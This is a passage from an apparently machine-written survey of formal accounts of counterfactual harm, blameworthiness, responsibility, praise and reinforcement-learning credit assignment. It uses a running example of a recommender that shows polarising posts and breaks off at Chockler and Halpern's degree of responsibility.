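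Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which they call interventionist harm. Their example is a strong argument against counting how many people a treatment harms, but a weaker one against the measure Richens and colleagues proposed, which keeps one default and accounts for how much worse off people are. If the ranks serve as utilities, each option averages 3.5, so expected harm equals expected benefit in every comparison and the cycle disappears.

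Applied work still often counts the people harmed. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate, the proportion of people who do worse under an action than they would under an alternative that is worse on average, and a harm value, how much they lose. It concentrates on the rate, which gives a trivial loss the same weight as a disastrous one. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that restrict a person to a shortlist of answers. Their method limits how often the shortlist makes someone fail who would have succeeded alone. Using data from two studies of human predictions, they found a trade-off between reducing this harm and improving accuracy. The person's unaided performance is a fairly natural baseline here, which may be why it needs no long defence.

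*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* applies the idea to an AI system's beliefs. It proves that an observer can use the system's behaviour to bound how much harm the system expects a decision to cause, compared with a baseline decision.

Adam Wingårdh makes a more sweeping objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that the victim would not have been. Peet and Pitcovski raise a related problem in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022). They argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial.

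The recommender's model always yields an answer, because E determines how each user would have reacted to the other post. But if a user's reaction to the plain post would have been random, E represents a fact that does not exist. Interventionist harm avoids this problem because it uses only averages, but that also means it cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

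## How much blame one agent bears

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is the amount by which an action raised the probability of a bad outcome, reduced if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent. Like interventionist harm, it can be calculated from averages alone.

### The definition

Let a be what the agent did, a′ an alternative and φ the outcome. The calculation has three steps:

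1. Find the increase in probability, δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′))). The probabilities are those from before the agent acted, and they can reflect doubts about the equations as well as about the background variables.
2. Multiply δ by a mitigation factor, (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N. Here c is the expected cost of an action, measured in the agent's utility, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The factor is 1 if the alternative costs no more than the action.
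3. Do this for every available alternative and take the largest result.

The mitigation factor lowers an agent's blame when preventing the harm would have required a sacrifice. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so he did nothing and Tom died. Doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame Bob. If dying would have reduced his utility by 100 units, his degree of blameworthiness is (101 − 100)/101, or about 0.01, when N = 101, and 0.9 when N = 1,000. A larger N gives the agent's sacrifice less weight, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is "somewhat subjective".

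In another of their examples, six people will die unless an agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. Assuming that pulling the lever has no downside, an agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for each of the others. So an agent who could have acted better is not necessarily blameworthy for everything that happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to a prosecutor deciding which outcomes to charge a defendant with.

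The result therefore depends on how we describe the outcome. If the recommender shows ten users the polarising post instead of the plain one, the probability that a given user becomes polarised rises by 0.7. The probability that at least one of the ten becomes polarised rises by only 0.35, because the plain post would probably have polarised somebody anyway. The probability that all ten become polarised rises by 0.11.

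Unlike the counterfactual measure of harm, the degree of blameworthiness does not depend on a default action, so a company cannot lower it by pointing out that other platforms also show polarising posts. The company can still argue about which alternatives were really available.

### The recommender's blame

In both case A and case B, δ is 0.7, and this is the recommender's degree of blameworthiness if costs do not count. Now suppose that lost clicks count as a cost and N = 1. In case B, the plain post gets 0.72 − 0.34 = 0.38 fewer clicks than the polarising one, so the degree falls to

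0.7 × (1 − 0.38) = 0.434.

The recommender's blame would rise again if the funny post from the discussion of intention were available. That post polarises no more users than the plain one and gets 0.54 expected clicks, so choosing it would lose only 0.18 clicks, and the recommender's blame would be 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.574.

In the simple graph, the recommender in case B is to blame for polarising people, even though it does not intend to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate components of moral responsibility, because they think it is unclear how to combine the last two. They also admit that "blameworthiness" may be the wrong word, since some people would say that whoever diverts the trolley is responsible for the one man's death but should not be blamed for it.

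Psychologists draw a similar distinction between blame and responsibility. According to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), classic theories of attribution allow an excuse or justification to reduce blame while responsibility remains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure falls between the two concepts. It leaves out intention, which they associate with blame, but allows for costs, which look more like an excuse.

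The measure also does not depend on what happened after the action, so it gives the same figure for the users with E = 5 and E = 1, and for a steadfast user who did not become polarised. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, published in 2008, in which people judged how wrong an action was largely by what the agent believed and wanted, but judged how much punishment was deserved partly by what the action caused. The degree of blameworthiness seems better suited to judgements of wrongness than to judgements of punishment.

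### Should profit be an excuse?

Bob has a good excuse for not saving Tom, because doing so would have killed him. But the recommender's blame is reduced because polarising people gets more clicks, and it falls further as the clicks increase. If the polarising post in case B got 0.9 expected clicks instead of 0.72, the recommender's degree of blameworthiness would fall from 0.434 to about 0.31.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a partial answer. They describe costs as features of an action, such as difficulty, danger and emotional upheaval, and lost revenue does not obviously belong on that list. But their formal conditions require only that the chosen variables make actions costly and that leaving any of them out would not raise the cost. Beyond that, the choice depends partly on the modeller. Clicks meet these conditions in case B but fail them in case A, because the conditions apply to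 every possible user and steadfast users click more on the plain post. This difference between the cases has nothing to do with whether lost clicks are a good excuse.

The choice of N matters just as much. In case B, N has to be greater than 0.38. Blame is 0.035 if N is 0.4 and 0.67 if N is 10. Someone defending the recommender can therefore get almost any figure below 0.7 without disputing any facts about the post or its effects.

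Later proposals have tended to widen the excuse. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) build a system that learns the probabilities and utilities from data and computes the degree of blameworthiness. They replace the cost of an action with its negated expected utility, so any gain the agent gives up counts as a cost. In case A, the recommender's blame is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.574. They also require N to be greater than the highest expected utility of any action, which is 0.72 in case B, so blame there cannot fall below about 0.33.

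Their system can also learn a utility function from past decisions by assuming that people choose an option more often when it has higher expected utility. This is a reasonable way to infer what decision-makers want, but using it to decide what excuses them is worrying. If most recommenders in the data pursued clicks, the system would assign clicks a high utility and treat giving them up as a large loss. A recommender that wrongly pursued clicks would then receive less blame, partly because so many others had done the same.

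Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) make the discount for efficiency explicit in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. In one of their case studies, a language model grades essays when its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. This costs less than having people grade every essay but may produce more wrong grades. The paper multiplies the increase in errors by a discount factor that depends on the expected cost of a decision under each arrangement, so the savings reduce the blame. This reduction is easier to defend if the savings pay for something the students need than if the company selling the software keeps them. The formula treats both cases the same because it uses only the size of the saving.

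*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) treats competing values as excuses instead of reducing blame by a number. An agent has no excuse for choosing a strategy if another would have done at least as well on every value and better on one. This avoids having to choose N, but the modeller still has to decide which values count. If clicks count, the recommender in case B presumably has an excuse, since the plain post gets fewer of them.

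### Whose probabilities and whose values

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think an agent's own probabilities can be the wrong standard for blame. A drunk driver who runs over a pedestrian may honestly have thought an accident was unlikely. A doctor prescribes a drug that she believes is safe, and it kills a patient with a heart condition, a risk described in literature she had received but was too lazy to read. Judged by their own probabilities, neither is very blameworthy. For the doctor, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the probabilities she would have had if she had read the warning. Halpern also says in his work on causation and blame that a doctor's actual epistemic state may matter less than the one she should have had.

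The difference can be very large. Suppose the recommender's designers never tested the polarising post, and their model predicts that it will polarise 12 per cent of users, which gives a δ of 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02. A trial would have shown that the true figure was 80 per cent, which gives a δ of 0.7. If the designers' own estimate set the standard, they could avoid almost all the blame by not running the trial. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes an objective standard, which counts what a party should reasonably have known as well as what it knew, so that nobody can escape responsibility through poor documentation or inadequate safety assessments.

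An objective standard still needs some way to establish what was foreseeable. *Operational Agency* (2026), which takes a legal perspective, suggests using the AI system's own predictions and risk assessments as evidence. Courts already use manufacturers' internal documents this way, including the cost-benefit memos about the Ford Pinto's fuel system. Under American agency law, the care expected of an agent depends partly on its special skills and knowledge. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) infers from this rule that people should expect more from more capable AI agents, but it also questions whether a foreseeability test suits highly unpredictable systems.

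Some of this disagreement may come from using two models of responsibility at once. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a model based on intention, which requires actual knowledge of the facts, from one based on negligence, which requires an agent to avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences. The drunk driver did not know he would hit anyone, but he was certainly negligent.

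Qi and colleagues apply an objective standard to the AI system itself. Suppose a model grades an essay wrongly without asking for human review, and the reviewer would have made the same mistake. They still hold the model and whoever designed the mechanism for requesting review responsible, because a responsible system should always consider the possible benefit of asking. Since asking would have made no difference, the model is responsible for failing to meet a standard, not for making the outcome worse.

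The same question applies to values, since an epistemic state includes a utility function as well as probabilities. Suppose a decent recommender would subtract 0.6 from its utility for each polarised user. In case B, the polarising post would then be worth 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24 and the plain post 0.34 − 0.06 = 0.28. If all of an action's expected utility counts towards its cost, as in Hammond and Belle's version, the plain post no longer has the higher cost, and the recommender's blame returns to 0.7. This deals with the objection about profit, but the evaluator has to decide how much polarisation matters before calculating the blame for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people will be far from agreeing on the probabilities and utilities of a "reasonable" person. They suggest using a set of probability distributions instead of one, which would presumably give a range of blame.

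Knowing more can also reduce an agent's blame. In an example based on a paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. Jones does not know that another man, Black, would have persuaded him to shoot Smith if he had not used the poison. Jones thinks that Smith's death depends on him, so his degree of blameworthiness is high. If he had been certain that Black would succeed, δ and his degree of blameworthiness would both have been 0, even though he intended to kill Smith.

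Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. They compare Jones to a voter whose candidate the army would install regardless of the election result. They add that nobody could be certain the army would succeed, so the voter would normally keep some blame. The same conclusion is much harder to accept for a murderer.

### Beckers's conditions for responsibility

Beckers does not accept it, and his definition of moral responsibility is partly an attempt to avoid it. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

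- Control: the agent had control over its action.
- Causation: the action caused the outcome, under his CNESS definition.
- Knowledge: the agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

He calls the last of these the epistemic condition. He states it using the agent's own probabilities, although he also says the agent should have been able to foresee the outcome. The drunk driver and the careless doctor are therefore a problem for him too, unless he replaces their probabilities as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest.

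The condition combines two older ideas. In 2012, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed that a responsible agent is one that failed to minimise the probability of causing the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure uses the probability of the outcome, whoever causes it. Lowering one probability usually lowers the other, but Beckers constructs a case in which it does not.

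Two assassins each control one of the two switches on a bomb with three detonators. One detonator works if only the first switch is on, another works if only the second is on, and the third works whenever the first switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that his colleague will turn on the first switch. He turns on his own, which guarantees an explosion. His colleague does nothing, and the bomb goes off.

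| Second assassin's switch | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 0.4 |
| Off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If he turns his switch on, he causes the explosion only if his colleague's switch is off. If his colleague's is on, the third detonator sets off the bomb without his help. If he leaves his switch off and his colleague's is on, two detonators work at once, and one of them works only because his switch is off, so leaving it off counts as a cause. Turning the switch on therefore makes him less likely to cause an explosion but makes an explosion more likely. Under Braham and van Hees's condition he would not be responsible, which is clearly wrong, since he knowingly turned a probable explosion into a certain one. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should take priority.

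But an action's effect on the probability of the outcome cannot be all that matters. Suppose an assassin shoots someone while certain that another assassin will also shoot. His shot does not change the probability of death, so under a condition based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure he is not responsible. If the other assassin is equally certain about him, nobody is responsible. The same would be true of a firing squad with ten reliable members. Beckers's condition avoids this result because each shooter could have avoided causing the death by holding fire, even though death would have been just as likely.

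This works only if the probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose the trainee from the earlier example hits his target 99 per cent of the time, and his supervisor, who never misses, will shoot only if the trainee does not. The trainee lowers the probability of death from 1 to 0.99 by shooting, so he fails the epistemic condition and is not responsible for a killing that he carried out. That might be fair if he fired to give the victim a chance, but the condition does not depend on why he fired. A rule that gives the probability of the outcome strict priority will produce results like this whenever the backup is slightly better than the agent.

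### Beckers's degree of responsibility

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is different from the measure with the same name that Chockler and Halpern devised for groups. First, take the alternatives that make the outcome least likely, and among those choose the one that gives the agent the lowest probability of causing it. Call this a*. If the agent is responsible at all, its degree of responsibility is

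P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a*)) + α × max(0, P(a causes φ) − P(a* causes φ)).

The number α is the weight given to causing the outcome. For the bomb, the degree of blame is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, because the term with α is zero. For the assassin who is certain that another will shoot, it is 0 + α × 1 = α.

For the recommender, the polarising post raises both the probability of polarisation and the probability of causing it by 0.7. With α = 0.2, the degree is 0.7 + 0.14 = 0.84 for a user whom the post actually polarised. The following table compares the measures in case B for two users who saw the polarising post and became polarised.

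| Measure | User with E = 5 | User with E = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of blameworthiness, ignoring costs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Degree of blameworthiness, counting lost clicks, N = 1 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| Beckers's degree of responsibility, α = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0 |

Beckers does not say what α should be, so it is a free parameter, like N. His measure can also exceed 1. With α = 0.5, the figure of 0.84 would become 1.05.

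Some psychological evidence supports letting responsibility depend on what agents expect. In one example, a reliable assassin shoots 95 per cent of the time and a hesitant one 5 per cent. Each knows the other's record, and both shoot, although one bullet would have been enough. By their own reckoning, the reliable assassin's shot raised the probability of death from 0.05 to 1, and the hesitant one's raised it from 0.95 to 1, so the reliable assassin is more responsible. If both bullets were needed, the order would be reversed. Beckers says that this fits experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado, who found in 2021 that people hold an agent who acts typically more responsible when one action is enough, and an agent who acts unusually more responsible when both are necessary. The agreement concerns only the order of the judgements, so it does not help to choose α.

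Beckers leaves costs out because he thinks responsibility is necessary for blame but not sufficient. By his definition, Bob is fully responsible for Tom's death, since he could have prevented it. Whether Bob deserves blame depends on what saving Tom would have cost, whether the outcome was bad, and whether it was worse than the alternative. Beckers leaves these questions to a later theory of blame, so he postpones the objection about profit without answering it.

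This ordering conflicts with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's figures for the user with E = 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign the recommender some blame for her polarisation, whereas Beckers holds that it is not responsible and so cannot be to blame. His remark about the slower assassin, whose bullet misses, suggests a way to reconcile the two views. He says the assassin is not responsible for the death, but his act is still blameworthy. Similarly, showing the polarising post was equally bad in both cases, but its bad result occurred in only one. The choice of measure then depends partly on whether the aim is to judge the act or to attribute its consequences to the agent.

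### Whether running correctly is control

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside questions about free will and assume that agents always have choices. Beckers assumes that a working AI system always meets the control condition, because he counts any action that results from "the correct operation of its program" as under the system's control.

For a conventional program, the control condition excludes actions that result from bugs and hardware faults. Correct operation is less clear for a system that has learned its behaviour. If it means that the computer did the arithmetic properly, almost everything the system does will qualify, and so will everything a working digital thermostat does. If it means that the system did what its designers wanted, a recommender that polarised users when its designers didn't want it to was not in control. The condition would then fail in many of the cases where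 people most want to know who is responsible. Beckers assumes very little about agency so that his definition applies to current systems, and a thermostat would fail the epistemic condition anyway, but the control condition then excludes very little.

The philosopher Christian List sets a higher standard in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He argues that an agent controls an action if its beliefs, goals or intentions make the difference to whether it acts. This means the agent would not have acted without the relevant state, but would have acted with it in similar circumstances. An AI system can meet this standard even if its algorithm is deterministic, as long as its goals and beliefs sometimes explain its actions better than the details of the algorithm do.

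A recommender that predicts how users will react and picks the post with the most expected clicks would probably pass this test, since it would choose differently if it expected different reactions. A recommender that had learned to show everyone the polarising post could fail even if it worked perfectly. Other accounts require more. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who require agents to understand and accept the mechanism by which they make moral decisions.

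An agent may also need more than control to be held responsible. In 2011, List and Philip Pettit proposed that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options morally, and has the control needed to choose between them. A recommender that only predicts clicks cannot make moral judgements, however much control it has. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) accepts that a language model might make such judgements but doubts that it has the relevant control, because writing that an action is better is not the same as carrying it out. This part of her argument is weaker for systems that can act through software tools. She also argues that control over individual pieces of text does not extend to the wider patterns of harm that may emerge from them, and that it is unclear what penalty could hold a model responsible in practice.

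Dai would shift attention to the people who build AI systems. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that they never lose control. If a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person, he meets the control condition because he could have left it switched off. This seems right, but how much blame he deserves also depends on what he expected, or should have expected, the weapon to do. Suppose it kills the wrong person once in every hundred uses, and the only alternative was a soldier who would do so once in every two hundred. The commander's degree of blameworthiness for the death is then at most 0.005, even though he fully controlled the decision to use the weapon.

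## Credit: praise for good outcomes and credit assignment in learning

Suppose instead that the autonomous weapon was half as likely as the soldier to kill the wrong person. People might then give the commander credit for choosing the weapon. The engineers who train the weapon's software use the word "credit" differently. In machine learning, credit assignment means working out how much each action or agent contributed to a reward, so that training can reinforce whatever helped. Both kinds of credit compare what an agent did with something else that could have happened, but for different purposes.

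### Why praise is not blame in reverse

Bob does nothing, and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, so if we apply the degree of blameworthiness to Tom's survival, Bob scores 1, the maximum. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it would be strange to praise him for that, so for praise they compare an action with a default, usually doing nothing or doing what people expect, rather than with every alternative.

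Cost also works differently, because an agent deserves more praise if it made a sacrifice. But someone might work very hard for one goal and achieve a second as a by-product, when there was a much easier way to achieve the second. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count only the cost of the least costly action that would have been at least as effective. They also set the degree of praiseworthiness to zero if the agent did not intend the good outcome, however large the benefit.

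### A formula that needs correcting

Let a₀ be the default action and δ the amount by which the agent's action raised the probability of the good outcome compared with a₀. M is a number that sets how much costs matter, like N in the measure of blame. In the full version of their paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the degree of praiseworthiness for an intended outcome as

δ + max(0, (1 − δ) × min (M − c(a₀) + c(a′)) / M),

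where the minimum is over the actions a′ that are at least as effective as the agent's.

This can exceed 1. In case B, suppose the recommender subtracts 0.6 from its utility for each polarised user, like the decent recommender in the discussion of blame. It shows the plain post, which is worth 0.28 to it. If someone guaranteed that opinions would stay as the plain post leaves them, the polarising post would be worth 0.38 and the recommender would switch to it, so it intends to leave its users unpolarised. The default is the polarising post, because other platforms show it. The plain post raises the chance that a user stays unpolarised from 0.2 to 0.9, so δ is 0.7, and it brings 0.38 fewer clicks. With M = 1, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.38 = 1.114.

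Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner chose this form to keep the degree from exceeding 1. As printed, however, the formula gives a degree above 1 whenever δ is less than 1 and every equally effective action costs more than the default. If the least costly such action costs the same as the default, the degree is exactly 1, even if the action barely changed the probability. The shorter version in the 2018 conference proceedings does not resolve this, because there they give a simpler formula, note that its result might exceed 1, and refer readers to the full paper for the definition.

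The intended fraction was probably (c(a′) − c(a₀)) / M. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want praise to rise towards 1 as the cost increases, and this version does that. It also explains the max(0, …), because the corrected fraction is negative if a cheaper action would have worked as well. The printed fraction stays positive as long as M is larger than any of the costs. With the correction, the recommender's degree of praiseworthiness is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.814.

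The corrected formula still gives odd results. If an action guarantees a good outcome that would otherwise have been impossible, δ is 1 and the cost makes no difference. Bob therefore gets as much praise for saving Tom by throwing him a rope as for giving up his own life to save him, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that risking one's life is particularly praiseworthy. Someone who accepts a cost close to M for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a stranger also scores almost 1, provided no action with a lower cost would have worked as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hope to test how people assign degrees of praise, and these cases would be worth including.

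The default matters as much for praise as for harm. If the plain post is the default, the recommender gets no praise for showing it. If the default is other platforms' polarising posts, a company could claim praise for showing anything milder.

### Sparing users without intending to

The recommender trained on the path-specific objective also shows the plain post in case A. Compared with an ordinary recommender, it raises by 0.7 the chance that a user stays unpolarised. But its objective excludes the post's effect on opinions, so it does not intend to keep anyone unpolarised, and its degree of praiseworthiness is zero.

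Most philosophers would accept this verdict. Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers (2023), in *Moral Bookkeeping*, report widespread agreement that praise requires intention and blame does not. The usual argument is that a praiseworthy person does the right thing for the right reasons, whereas ignoring those reasons is enough to deserve blame. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because it is good for business, is the classic example of someone who does the right thing without the right reasons. The recommender resembles him in that it shows the plain post only because users like it more.

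Other people seem to be less strict. Douven and colleagues analysed the answers of 251 people who read stories such as one in which a company chairman starts a programme to make money, and the programme also affects the environment. Participants rated the chairman, or a similar character, from −10 for maximum blame to 10 for maximum praise.

| What the story includes | Good side effect | Bad side effect |
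|---|---|---|
| Only the side effect | 5.34 | −1.58 |
| The side effect, and the character's indifference to it | 1.58 | −3.34 |

When nobody had told the character about the side effect, participants gave more praise for a lucky benefit than blame for an unlucky harm. Douven and colleagues suspect that good outcomes bias people by putting them in a good mood, which makes them generous. They also argue that such praise cannot encourage people to act well, because the side effect played no part in the decision.

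The verdict of no praise seems right for the recommender, because its good behaviour depends on circumstances it is indifferent to. In case B, the same recommender polarises eight users in ten. But its designers may deserve praise. If they adopted the path-specific objective to protect users' opinions, they intended the benefit and gave up 0.18 clicks per user to get it. Their degree of praiseworthiness is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.754, if we treat their choice of objective as the action and the ordinary objective as the default, and if no option that lost fewer clicks would have worked as well.

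### How training estimates an action's contribution

A learning program has to decide which of its past actions to repeat, a problem Marvin Minsky wrote about in 1961. Simple methods credit an action with every reward that comes after it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares this to the fallacy of assuming that whatever follows an event was caused by it. Other methods give more credit to more recent actions, but the action that mattered may have come much earlier.

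A better approach is to subtract the reward that would have been expected otherwise. The advantage of an action is its expected reward minus the average expected reward under the program's current policy. Suppose the recommender in case A is still choosing posts by tossing a fair coin. The polarising post gets 0.52 expected clicks and the plain one 0.34, for an average of 0.43. The advantage is +0.09 for the polarising post and −0.09 for the plain one, so training makes the polarising post more common.

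Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the reward and work backwards. One version of their method multiplies the total reward Z by

c = 1 − π(a) / h(a | Z),

where π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and h(a | Z) is the probability that it chose a, given that the total reward was Z.

Out of 100 users, 50 see each post. The polarising post gets 26 clicks and the plain post 17, so the probability that a user who clicked saw the polarising post is 26/43, or about 0.60. The credit for a click after the polarising post is 1 − 0.5/0.60, or about 0.17. For a click after the plain post, it is about −0.26, because a click makes it less likely that the user saw the plain post. Averaging over users who click and users who don't gives the same +0.09 and −0.09 as before. If both posts were equally likely to get a click, the credit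 for a click would be zero.

Although this calculation looks back from the outcome, it uses only the association between posts and clicks, which shows the effect of the posts here because a coin flip determined which post each user saw. It does not estimate what a particular user would have done. Two users who saw the same post and clicked produce the same credit, even if only one of them would also have clicked on the other post. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tries to get closer to the individual case by using information from later in an episode to estimate what the other actions would have earned, without needing a model of the environment.

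### When several agents share a reward

A team reward does not show which agent earned it. Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed in the early 2000s, deal with this by replacing one agent's action with a default and leaving the others' actions as they were. The agent's difference reward is

D = r(all actual actions) − r(the same actions, but with this agent's default).

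The second term does not depend on what the agent did, so any action by the agent that increases D also increases the team's reward. But calculating D usually requires a simulator, and somebody has to choose the default.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both requirements with a method called COMA. During training, a single critic learns to estimate the team's expected reward Q for every combination of actions. An agent's advantage is then

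Q(all actual actions) − Σ π(u′) × Q(the same actions, but with this agent's action u′),

where the sum runs over the actions the agent could have taken, and π(u′) is the probability that it would have taken each one. The agent's own usual behaviour replaces the default. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing a difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. Foerster and colleagues tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit and seeing only part of the battlefield. On average it did significantly better than similar methods, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see everything.

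Suppose two robots can each sound a fire alarm by pressing a button, and the team gets a reward of 1 if the alarm sounds. The default action is not to press, and each robot's policy is to press half the time.

| Who presses | Team reward | Difference rewards (robot 1, robot 2) | COMA advantages (robot 1, robot 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only robot 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

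When both robots press, neither gets credit, because the alarm would have sounded without either one. This is the but-for test, which fails here as it did for the two assassins. Zero is still a reasonable training signal, because neither robot would have done worse if it alone had held back. If each press reduced the team's reward by 0.1, both difference rewards would be −0.1, which correctly reflects that one press was wasted. But if both robots responded by holding back, the alarm would not sound.

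COMA's figures also depend on how often the robots press. If each robot pressed 90 per cent of the time, robot 1's advantage for being the only one to press would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If neither pressed, each robot's advantage would be −0.9.

### Credit assignment for language-model agents

Recent work applies these ideas to language models that reason at length or use tools. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 56 propose a new way to assign credit: 21 for reasoning, 31 at least partly for agents that interact with an environment, and 4 for several agents at once.

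The main difficulty is that many steps can separate an action from its reward, and often the only feedback is whether the whole task succeeded. A model working on a hard competition problem may write 10,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before its answer is marked right or wrong. An agent that browses the web or writes software may take from 10 to more than 100 turns and often uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

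A common training method called GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and every token in a failed one gets about −0.58. If one bad tool call on turn 3 ruins an attempt, dozens of correct later steps receive the same penalty. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts but becomes less informative as they get longer.

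According to *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, assigning credit across several turns "remains less settled" than assigning it within one response. Some methods use situations that recur across attempts as points of comparison. Others reward each turn separately or use the information gained from a search as a guide.

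Zhang warns against treating all these quantities as the same. A step can provide information or look sensible without contributing to success. The causal credit for a step is the difference in expected reward between the action taken and a reference action, starting from the same state. It depends on the reference action and on how the agent behaves afterwards, so researchers have to specify both. If they can restore the state and run both actions from it, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of this credit. Feeding the earlier text back into the model is not enough to restore the state, because it may not recreate the model's internal state and does not reset a website or a database.

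Without such experiments, the records may not even show whether an action helped. Zhang proves this with an example, which we make concrete here. An agent answers questions with either a search engine or a database, depending on something the records leave out. It uses each half the time, and every answer is correct. The search engine might have worked on every question, and the database only on the questions where the agent used it. The credit for choosing the search engine over the database would then be +0.5. But the reverse fits the records equally well, and would make the credit −0.5.

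Of 42 methods that Zhang examined in detail, 32 explicitly address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps, 19 address limits on replaying an attempt, and only 7 address how one agent's action can change what another does. These counts don't measure how well the methods handle those problems.

### Why neither kind of credit can replace the other

Praise and credit assignment can use the same calculation. If the reward is 1 when a user stays unpolarised and 0 otherwise, and the default is the polarising post, then the plain post's average difference reward is 0.7. This is also the value of δ in the measure of praise.

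But credit assignment works with whatever reward the designers choose. In case A, training on clicks gives the polarising post a positive advantage, and a more accurate method would only teach the recommender to polarise people sooner. Someone has to decide that an outcome is good before anyone can deserve praise for it, and calculating contributions to a reward does not show whether the outcome is good.

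A program that learns by trial and error may begin by acting almost at random, so it does not intend its first successes. If training reinforced only intended successes, the program might never start learning. Douven and colleagues' objection to praising lucky benefits therefore does not apply to reinforcement, which can make an action more common even if the program did not predict the action's result.

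Credit in training also disappears as good behaviour becomes reliable. A lifeguard who always rescues drowning swimmers would have an advantage of zero for each rescue, because rescuing is no better than her usual action. That makes sense for training, since she has nothing left to learn, but it isn't a good reason to stop thanking her. Praise avoids this result only if it compares the rescue with a default other than her usual action, such as staying on the beach.

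Suppose two lifeguards jump in and save a swimmer whom either could have saved alone. Each has a difference reward of zero. If each had thought there was an even chance that the other would jump, δ would be 0.5 for both, and both would deserve some praise. If each had been certain that the other would jump, δ would be zero, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure neither would deserve any praise for the rescue.

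## Dividing blame among several agents

Several agents can escape blame in the same way that the two lifeguards lost their praise. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks at least ten others will very probably overfish, concludes that his own restraint would achieve nothing, and overfishes too, so the fish die.

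One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine of the others overfish. Suppose he thinks each of the others will overfish with probability 0.2, independently. The chance of exactly nine is then about 0.0017, and if we ignore costs, this is his degree of blameworthiness. The figures for all 100 fishermen add up to only 0.17, although the fish were almost certain to die and the fishermen could have saved them by acting together. We also cannot raise the fisherman's figure by replacing his beliefs with more reasonable ones, as we could for the drunk driver, because the fisherman predicted exactly what happened.

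### Counting the changes that would make an action decisive

One remedy is to consider what an action would have achieved if other people had also acted differently. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an action's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. If the action is not a cause of the outcome, the degree is 0. They use the original Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, from 2001.

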